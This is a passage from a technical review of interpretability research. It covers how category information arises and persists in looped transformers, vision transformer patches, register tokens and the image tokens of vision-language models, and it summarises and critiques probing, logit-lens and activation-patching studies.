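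- In its own experiments, *Extending Reasoning* found that two kinds of injection gained 0.3 to 0.5 points on two models and lost 0.1 to 0.2 on a third.

Injection helped only with prompt details, which suggests that the burden of preserving the input depends on the task. If that burden were serious in every model, injection should have helped more consistently.

Injected information can also be lost. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) points out that the vector left over from the previous pass may already have a component along the injected one. If the injection has strength 2 in some direction and the old vector contributes −1.5, the next pass receives only 0.5. The paper proposes removing that component from the old vector first, so that the next pass receives the full 2.

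Huginn, a looped language model that receives its input again on every pass, gives the clearest example of recomputation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that content from the input stayed readable over all sixteen passes, which on its own could suggest that the model carries it forward. But when the experimenters switched the injected input partway through to a prompt that differed by one word, the final answer changed to fit the new prompt in all 30 trials, even when the switch came after twelve passes. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one ranked near the top within about four. Weakening the injection to a quarter of its strength for only the last four passes ruined the output on all eight prompts tested.

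Huginn receives the input embedding again at every pass and derives the content from it anew, even though a probe would show the content persisting throughout. An ordinary transformer receives the embedding only once, so its later layers have only the embedding that is still part of the residual stream and whatever attention can retrieve from earlier positions.

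## How meaning arises and persists in vision transformers

A language model can look up a trained vector for the token "apple", but a vision transformer starts from a linear projection of pixels, where a linear probe cannot detect even some simple categories, such as "striped". If g is a plain grey patch and s is a stripe pattern, then g + s and g − s are both striped patches, with light and dark swapped. Because the embedding is linear, any linear probe scores the plain patch exactly halfway between the two striped ones, so if both striped patches score above the threshold for "striped", the plain one does too. An MLP could separate these patches in one layer, but recognizing an apple takes many such steps, and often evidence from several patches.

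### Reading a class from a single patch

To see when the category appears, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, adapted the logit lens to images. A classifier ends with a matrix E that has one row per class, and normally applies it only to the final vector of the class token. They applied E to every patch's vector after every layer and recorded where the correct class ranked:

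class identifiability = 1 − (number of classes that score higher than the correct one) / (number of classes)

The score is 1 when the correct class ranks first and nearly 0 when it ranks last. In all seven model variants tested, the average score rose over the layers, at the patches and at the class token. By the last layer, the correct class ranked first at 60.7% of patches in ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and 32-pixel patches, and at 72.6% in the 24-layer ViT-L/16.

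Patches that show the object reached high scores earlier than background patches, but in the deepest layers both scored high. The background patches' high scores come partly from the background itself. When Vilas and colleagues deleted the object's patches from the input of ViT-B/32, the share of background patches that ranked the class first fell only from 56.2% to 38.7%. The model has evidently learned which surroundings go with which class. Deleting the background instead lowered the share for object patches from 71.9% to 44.7%.

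Attention and the MLPs contributed at different depths. Around the second-to-last layer, the MLPs raised the correct class's score at the largest number of patches, while in other layers they did so less often than chance. Their late outputs also matched the rows of E most closely. Attention made weaker updates towards the class, but earlier and at more patches. The MLP peak comes just before the end because no attention follows the MLP in the last layer, so that MLP's output at a patch cannot reach the class token.

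The early MLPs may do more than these figures suggest, because E, like the logit lens, can miss early features, such as "round" or "green", that later layers turn into "apple".

### Models that classify well and decode badly

A more basic problem with applying E to patches is that training fits E only to the class token. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested whether, in dozens of models, the object's patches score higher for the correct class than the background patches do. For models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, they instead compared each patch with the caption "a photo of a …".

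| Model | Training | Images where the object's patches score higher on average |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | Class labels, with a different optimisation method | 6.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | Class labels | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 | Class labels | 1.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | Images alone, with a classifier added later | 63.5% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Images and captions | 2.0% |

In the models with very low percentages, the background looks more like the object than the object's own patches do, yet these classifiers are still accurate. Schaffer and colleagues also constructed a simple task that one small transformer can solve perfectly with infinitely many sets of weights. With some of these sets, the object's patches score higher, and with others the background does, so good performance doesn't guarantee either pattern.

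The rising curves that Vilas and colleagues report come from ordinary supervised classifiers, where decoding patches mostly works. In CLIP or the smaller DeiT, a low decoding score for an object's patches would be poor evidence that they lack information about what the object is.

### How much a patch can do alone

Vilas and colleagues also set all attention between different patches in ViT-B/32 to zero. The share of patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, about what guessing among a thousand classes would give. They conclude that patches can't develop a class representation in isolation.

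That conclusion is too strong, because the later layers of this model had never learned to work without attention. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained models under the restriction from the start. Before any attention head could write to the residual stream, its output had to pass through a noisy channel, and the model paid for whatever got through:

loss = classification loss + β · (information written by attention, summed over heads and patches)

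A head that sends every patch the same message incurs no penalty. The larger β is, the more a message has to improve classification to outweigh its penalty. Murphy used ViT-Tiny, which has 12 layers of three heads each, for 36 channels in total. The models learned 100 ImageNet classes and averaged the final patch vectors instead of using a class token.

| What attention may write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
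| Nothing (attention blocks removed) | 69.2% |
| About 1 nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches | 1 to 2 points higher |
| About 1 nat per patch | roughly 2 points higher again |
| Anything (ordinary ViT-Tiny) | 78.2% |

Without attention, the patches of a single image often favoured more than 50 different classes, yet averaging their predictions gave the right class more than two-thirds of the time. Much of the category information can therefore come from MLPs processing each patch separately. As attention was allowed to contribute more, the patches increasingly agreed on the class.

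The two experiments are compatible. Vilas and colleagues scored single patches against a thousand classes in a model that depended on attention, while Murphy pooled all the patches and used a hundred classes in a model that never had attention. Removing attention after training shows what a particular model relies on, but not what patches could have learned to do alone.

At the highest penalty on sending information that Murphy analysed in detail, β = 10, only one head, in the last layer, still sent any. It seemed to mark patches that resemble other parts of the picture. When Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch into 4, 16 or 64 other places, the head's signal grew with the number of copies. A head of this kind appeared in all three training runs. So the information most worth sending was whether a patch belongs to a repeated pattern, which isn't a category but presumably helps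 to identify many categories.

### From green to Granny Smith

Class scores measure only how close a vector is to the final answer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a fuller account of what comes before that answer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In blind ratings, they and 16 non-experts found the features at every layer easier to interpret than single neurons.

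Features for colours, lines and other simple patterns were common in the early layers, and features for objects and their parts were common in the later ones. The early features depended closely on the patch grid. For example, one detector for L-shaped corners responded when a corner lay within one patch but failed when the same corner was split across several. By layer 5 (counting from 0), another feature responded to the foreheads of very different animals. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to label, and some responded to things like the gap between two objects.

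The study also traced which features led to a particular answer. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in layers 0 to 5 were for green. A feature for round shapes appeared at layer 6 and one for round fruit at layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared at layer 9 and remained through the last layer analysed.

The supervised ViT uses at least some such features. For example, it recognises freight cars partly by the graffiti on them. For seven classes with a misleading cue like this, the researchers removed one feature for the cue. The model got better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures of the cue alone (from 0.854 to 0.904 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and its overall accuracy barely changed.

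The apple example is also a small test of whether features are carried forward. For each important feature, the researchers found the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction, and it was always among that layer's important features. In most pairs of layers, it also had the strongest estimated causal connection to the earlier feature. This is better evidence than similar directions alone, but the method averages each feature over all the patches, so it can't distinguish a "round fruit" feature that stayed in the same patch from one that attention copied to another.

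The researchers think that two features combined into a new one between layers 3 and 4. The two had cosines of 0.44 and 0.48 with the new feature, and their sum had a cosine of 0.62. This increase is weak evidence that they combined, because the sum of two nearly perpendicular vectors with similar positive cosines to a target is closer to the target than either vector. Another single feature in layer 3 had a higher cosine with the new feature, 0.68.

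### What the skip connections keep

Early work on vision transformers already suggested that much of the stream passes through unchanged. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the two things that are added at each block:

ratio = length of the incoming stream / length of what the block writes

In the first half of ViT-B/16, the class token passed mostly through the skip connections, the paths around each block, so the blocks changed it much less than they changed the patches. In the second half, the blocks changed the class token more than the patches. This pattern would be expected if the patches first develop their own content and the class token then collects it.

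Raghu and colleagues also trained models without the skip connections in one layer. The vectors before and after that layer had little in common, whereas in a normal model even early and late layers are quite similar. Accuracy fell by only 4% when the missing connections were in the middle of the model. The skip connections thus seem to make the layers similar, but a model trained without one set of them can still pass most of the necessary information through that layer. The similarity measure ignores rotation, so it can't show whether a feature keeps the same direction.

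Location also persists through many layers. In the last layer of a model with a class token, the vector at an interior patch still resembled its own square of the input more than any other. This was much less true of a model that averages its patches instead. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agree that location persists in every layer except the last, which they think discards it and acts as a learned form of pooling.

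The exception may arise because the last layer's patch outputs are usually unused. In a standard classifier, training doesn't reward them for representing their own patch. But the same weights run at every position, so a last layer that has learned to gather class information at the class token may do much the same at the patches.

### Background patches that describe the whole picture

In some large models, a few patches lose their local content well before the final layer. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that about 2% of the patch vectors in the largest DINOv2 model were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long vectors became distinct around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform areas such as plain background, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show.

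To find out what these vectors contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one randomly chosen patch per picture:

| What the classifier must name | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
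| Species of bird | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

The pixels of a high-norm patch were also harder to reconstruct. The representation of a patch of empty sky may therefore contain almost no information about that part of the sky and a great deal about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. A map of where "aircraft" is readable in the model would include the sky patch, although the evidence for it came from another part of the picture.

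Darcet and colleagues think the model reuses uninformative patches as storage. They gave it dedicated storage by adding registers, extra positions that start with learned vectors and are discarded at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared in models trained with registers. With DINOv2, a method that finds objects from patch vectors improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark, but with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, it got slightly worse.

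The vectors at high-norm patches seem to get much of their unusual length from the class token. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, followed background patches in DINOv2-L that end up receiving more attention from the class token than any part of the object does. The order of events was:

1. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches attended strongly to the class token.
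2. From about layer 17, their vectors became much longer.
3. Around layers 18 to 20, the class token began to attend strongly to them.

Blocking the first step throughout the network cut these patches' average length from 523 to 124 and reduced the attention they later received from the class token by about 60%. Partial blocking had smaller effects. Other patches changed much less, with average lengths of around 50 with or without blocking. So the class token is a major cause, but something else must explain why these patches remained more than twice as long as the others. The test measured length and attention, not how much information about the class the patches contained.

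Attention between the patches and the class token isn't always important. When Vilas and colleagues cut it in ViT-B/32, the class could be identified from just as many patches as before, so the information must have come from the patches themselves.

Later studies have made the original account less tidy:

- Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that the long vectors in the largest DINOv2 tend to occur in redundant areas. But they also found long vectors in some small models, and patches in DINOv2-L that attract a lot of attention without being unusually long.
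- *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons. Adding registers to a finished model worked about as well as training with them.
- In image generators that work directly on pixels, *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that some registers predict the picture's class with about 90% accuracy and others with about 2%. The longest vectors did worst, so length and global meaning don't have to go together.

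Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, seem to contradict Darcet and colleagues. Using sparse autoencoders, they found mostly textures and backgrounds in high-norm patches, and objects and other high-level concepts in registers. However, they used the small DINOv2, where Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers, and counted the longest 2.37% of patch vectors at one layer as high-norm, so these may be ordinary patches at the long end of the range. Their ablations don't settle what registers mean either, because removing the five weakest register features did almost as much damage as removing the five strongest.

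### A count that is readable in the wrong place

A classifier has to get its answer from the class token, so the class token seems the obvious place to look for meaning the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this with a 12-layer ViT-B/32 they had fine-tuned to count black shapes. Each picture contained one to ten squares and rectangles that exactly filled grid patches, and the model counted them perfectly.

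Their basic experiment used two pictures, one with shapes A and B and one with only A. They patched vectors from each run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed between "two" and "one". They made six exchanges, two for each kind of position. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single vectors.

| Position | Exchange changes the answer in | A probe reads the total count |
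|---|---|---|
| Shape B, or the empty patches in its place | Early layers | Poorly in early layers |
| Shape A, which is in both pictures | Middle layers | Imprecisely in middle layers, above 90% in the final ones |
| Class token | Final layers only | Above 90% from the middle layers |

The first row is expected, since copying B early on amounts to adding a shape to the picture. The second is more surprising, because shape A looks the same in both pictures, yet by the middle layers its vector reflects how many other shapes there are, and later layers use this. The vector holds only a rough signal of the number. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's vectors from a picture of three shapes into one with the rectangle alone, the answer rose from one to two, but never to three.

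The low probe scores for shape A are weaker evidence than the exchanges, because a linear probe trained on 750 pictures, with vectors of 768 numbers, can easily miss information that is present. But a probe on the class token scored above 90% with the same number of pictures, so the count is at least much easier to read from the class token.

The count was readable at the class token several layers before an exchange had any effect. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the class token from the patches at this stage. If so, a copied count of "two" would soon be overwritten by new evidence for "one". Later layers would then be computing the count again, so the failed exchange doesn't prove that the earlier count is useless. One could test this by exchanging the class token together with all the patches that still carry the count, then exchanging each group separately.

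The shapes' vectors show the opposite mismatch. In the final layers, the total can be decoded from them very accurately, but replacing them changes nothing. Replacing the last layer's output can't have an effect, because no attention block follows to use it.

A layer map made only with probes would therefore mislead anyone who wanted to change the model's count. It would point to the middle layers for the class token, where an exchange does nothing, and to the final layers for the shapes, which is also too late. Vilas and colleagues found a similar problem with object classes. In some inner layers of ViT-B/32, linear probes identified the class more accurately than E did, but a patch's probe score didn't predict how much the model's decision depended on that patch.

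A vision model can also use the information that a probe reads from it. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes from interventions on a vision encoder that the number features its probes found there drive the count. A probe's accuracy curve looks much the same whether or not the model uses the information, so mapping where a vision model uses a category requires exchanging or ablating activations at each layer, separately for the object, the background and the class token.

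## When image tokens enter a language model with meaning already attached

A vision-language model answers questions about a photograph by passing the output of an image model to a language model. In the common adapter design, which the open LLaVA models use, a vision encoder such as CLIP first turns the picture into one vector per patch. A small network called the adapter, or projector, then maps each vector to the length of the language model's residual stream. The resulting image tokens take up positions beside the text tokens:

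input = A(v₁), A(v₂), …, A(v₅₇₆), e("What"), e("is"), …

Here vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, A is the adapter, and e looks up a row of the embedding table. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 24 by 24 patches, which gives the 576 image tokens. Its adapter is a two-layer MLP, while the original LLaVA used a single matrix.

The language model's first layer therefore receives two different kinds of vector. The embedding row for "dog" is only a prior about the word. The vector for a patch of fur comes from a network of more than twenty layers and may already reflect that the fur belongs to a dog in the back of a car. Image vectors can thus carry conclusions about a particular picture when they enter the language model.

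The image usually comes before the question in the prompt. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the causal mask then stops image tokens from attending to the question, so their vectors are the same whatever the user asks.

### Removing the tokens over an object

In an early study of LLaVA, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested where the information about an object is located when it reaches the language model. They chose pictures with one small object of a given kind and kept only those where the model identified the object normally but failed once noise covered it. This excluded objects that the model could guess from the scene. They then replaced selected image tokens with an average image token, computed from 50,000 other pictures. They used an average to keep the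 vectors at a realistic length, because image token vectors are typically much longer than text token vectors.

The table shows how often an initially correct answer from LLaVA-1.5 became wrong.

| Image tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the picture | "Is there a …?" | Questions such as "What is on the bed?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Over the object and next to it (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
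| Most influential by a gradient method (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long, like registers (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The headline drop of over 70% occurs only when the neighbouring tokens are included, and it does not hold for the yes/no question. The neighbours probably matter because the encoder's attention has spread information about the object to them. The percentages in the first two columns seem to be calculated from about 40 pictures (28 of 39 is 71.8%), although the dataset had 4,318. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern with larger drops, of 83% to 96% for the object and its neighbours.

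These results show that the language model gets its information about an object mostly from the object's own region, but they can't show that the information already has the form of a category. Replacing the dog's pixels would make the dog just as hard to identify even if the adapter passed on raw pixels.

### Two explanations for words that appear late

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In 170 pictures with larger objects, they measured the share of object patches whose top word was the object's name. This share peaked at an average of 23.7%, around layer 26 of 33. Some of the other patches decoded to more specific words, such as "diam" (for "diamond") on a patterned sweater. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share also peaked late, but at only 6.5%.

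The language model may compute what the patches show gradually, over several layers, with the words appearing at the end of that process. Or the adapter's output may already contain the meaning in a form the lens can't decode, which later layers translate. The lens gives the same curve in both cases because it can decode only vectors like those of the last layer.

Blocking attention doesn't show whether the information exists in early layers either. When Neo and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the object's region in layers 1 to 10, accuracy did not change. Doing the same in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its normal level. The final position may receive the information late because it did not exist earlier, or because it was not yet in a usable form.

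Two tests can separate the explanations. The first is to decode the image tokens before any language-model layer has run, using a better reference than the unembedding. The second is to change only the adapter and check whether the alignment that appeared in late layers now appears in early ones. If the language model has to create the meaning, the decoding should fail and the alignment should still appear late.

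### Comparing patches with words in sentences

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with words in context, a better reference than the embedding table, which only has words without context. They ran almost three million picture captions through a language model and stored the vectors of the words at eight layers. For each image token, they then looked up the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, from any of those layers. A patch of a tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

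GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the picture. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested, it accepted 68% of image tokens, compared with 32% when the words came from the nearest rows of the embedding table and 24% when they came from the logit lens. In nine of the models, the researchers had trained only the adapter and kept the encoder and language model frozen. GPT-5 mostly accepted between 60% and 85% of image tokens in these models, from the input onwards. Replacing the adapter's MLP with a linear map made little difference.

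Image tokens at the input were typically closest to text vectors from the middle layers, around 8 to 16, and they changed little as they passed through the model. They resemble words that a language model has already processed in context, which would explain why the embedding table is a poor reference for them.

The 68% figure is generous because the judge accepted words for something in the surrounding patches, a related idea, or an object elsewhere in the picture, and because a reference set made of captions is biased towards words for visible things. Some larger models also scored much lower at first. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these low scores to a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed the problem, and the scores were then about 50% to 80% across the layers.

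Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* and found less meaning in the image tokens. An object patch passed only if the object's annotated label was among the five rows of the embedding table nearest to the patch. About 2% passed at the input and about 10% after layer 7. They also found that roughly 40% of LLaVA's image tokens were nearly the same in every picture, and that the model did no worse without them. So a picture's meaning may reach the language model early but occupy only some of the image tokens.

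### Finding directions without using words

Both kinds of lookup can find only what words express. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues avoided this limit in *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) by using independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the scores of a set of vectors are as statistically independent as possible. They gave 740 photographs, without any text, to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and fitted 740 directions to the image tokens at each layer. After fitting the directions, they checked what the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each one had in common.

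Some directions responded to broccoli or zebras, others to the upper left or lower right of any picture, and others to black regions. A direction counted as object-selective if most of its top 100 tokens showed the same kind of object, and as position-selective if those tokens' coordinates varied by less than the size of one token's region.

Object-selective directions were already common in the shallow layers of all three models and became rarer towards the middle. They became more common again in the deeper layers of Gemma and LLaVA but stayed rare in Qwen, where position-selective directions increased instead. A logit lens would largely miss the position directions, since "upper left" is not a likely next word. It is less clear that it would miss colour directions, because Veikherman and colleagues detected colours through the unembedding. The evidence for colour directions also consists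 of examples rather than counts.

The early object directions support the view that the encoder has already sorted patches by category. However, the criterion as described doesn't require the top 100 tokens to come from different photographs. With as many directions as photographs, a direction could meet it by singling out one picture with a large zebra. Qwen showed the same trend with only 74 directions, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Kitano and colleagues also note that when the count falls, object information may have spread over several directions rather than disappeared. They did not test whether the models use any of these directions.

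### Making the alignment happen at the first layer

The clearest test uses an adapter trained differently. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined a frozen encoder to a frozen language model with a linear adapter, then passed the image tokens through SAEs trained only on text. The image tokens gradually fit the text features better across layers, converging in the middle to late layers.

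Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same delay in two Gemma-2 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fit stayed poor through every layer, so late alignment isn't even universal. They then trained the linear adapter with an extra term:

loss = caption and answer loss + average of ‖SAE(h) − h‖² over selected layers

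Here h is the vector at an image position. The encoder, language model and SAEs stayed fixed. Image tokens now fitted the text features from the first layer in every language model tested. In Gemma-2-2B with the DINOv2 encoder, the strongest features also matched something in the picture about three times as often.

A linear adapter can't have worked out the categories itself. If a probe w reads a feature from an adapted vector Av, then

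w · (Av) = (Aᵀw) · v

so another linear probe, Aᵀw, could have read the same feature from the encoder's vector v. (This ignores any constant terms and whatever the language model's first layer does before the SAE reads the stream.) The information was therefore in the encoder's output in an easily readable form, and ordinary training had simply not placed it along the language model's own directions.

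Kravets and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding the text feature for one object to the patches showing another, for instance to turn a cat on a couch into a dog. With DINOv2 as the image encoder, replacement scored 1.46 using the new adapter and 0.06 using an ordinary one, on a scale from 0 to 2 that also penalised invented details. With CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, replacement scored only 0.18 using the new adapter.

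CLIP's strongest "cat" token often lay outside the cat. Across objects in Gemma-2-2B, CLIP's strongest token fell within the correct region only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. This result is compatible with the seemingly conflicting ablations of Neo and colleagues, who also used CLIP, because the model need not depend on the token where a feature is strongest.

### What the language model still contributes

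If image tokens already carry meaning when they enter the language model, the model should be able to skip much of its processing of them. Fan and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B by inserting image tokens at a later layer, or by setting the output of one kind of block to zero at image positions. Text positions could still attend to the image. The table gives benchmark scores.

| Change at image positions | General questions | Reading text in pictures | Finding a described object |
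|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 |
| Join at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 |
| Join at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| No attention output | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| No MLP output | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 |

Performance on general questions hardly dropped, which is hard to explain if the language model has to recognise the objects itself. But finding "the man on the left" depended heavily on attention between image tokens, so the language model does seem to compute some spatial relations. The altered models had extra training, which could have made up for the removed blocks. Each test also removed only one kind of block, so the other kind could still have changed the format.

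In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same tasks as pictures and as text, such as counting objects in a photograph or in a list. Image tokens resembled the matching text more closely in later layers, after the model had used them. Copying these late vectors back into earlier layers and running the model again raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. The experimenters picked the best pair of layers for each case, which inflates such gains, but the same procedure helped text less in about 79% of comparisons. The experiment doesn't show whether the late vectors helped because of their format or because they contained new information.

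The language model more plausibly creates meaning when it supplies facts that aren't visible in the picture. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which country a pictured glacier is in, and counted only cases where the model could identify the subject. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, while its underlying language model answered 30% correctly when given the subject's name in text. Eleven of the 14 models they tested did worse with pictures.

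In the LLaVA models, the early MLPs that normally retrieve facts at a name's tokens contributed little when the subject was shown in a picture. Copying those MLPs' outputs from the text-only model into LLaVA-style models fixed 35% of the selected errors on average, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that these models identify the subject too late to use the early MLPs. Their probes support this only indirectly, because the probes were applied to the question's tokens rather than the image's. Low probe accuracy in early layers may mean that attention had not yet moved information about the subject to the question's tokens, even if the image tokens already identified it. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more training on images, showed high probe accuracy from the early layers and lost little or no accuracy on factual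 recall.

### Errors despite readable evidence

A model can also answer wrongly even when the right answer is readable from its image tokens. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects. Their probe used the unembedding to rank the correct word against alternatives at every layer, then combined the ranks. A separate probe checked for evidence of the object itself. They estimate that the necessary evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

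To allow for probe errors, they added noise to the object, measured how often the probes then gave a negative result, and used that rate to calculate cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds assume that the probes give a negative result at least as often when the evidence is really absent as they do on the noisy pictures.

The evidence became readable at different layers for different properties. In Qwen, material was easy to read in early layers, while the readability of colour and object identity rose sharply near the end. A single curve for "visual meaning" would hide this difference. Because the probe works through the vocabulary, a late rise could again reflect the format.

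Veikherman and colleagues then increased attention from the text to the object's region at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they had not. Better access to the image tokens evidently helps, but most of the errors remained, even where the probes had found evidence.
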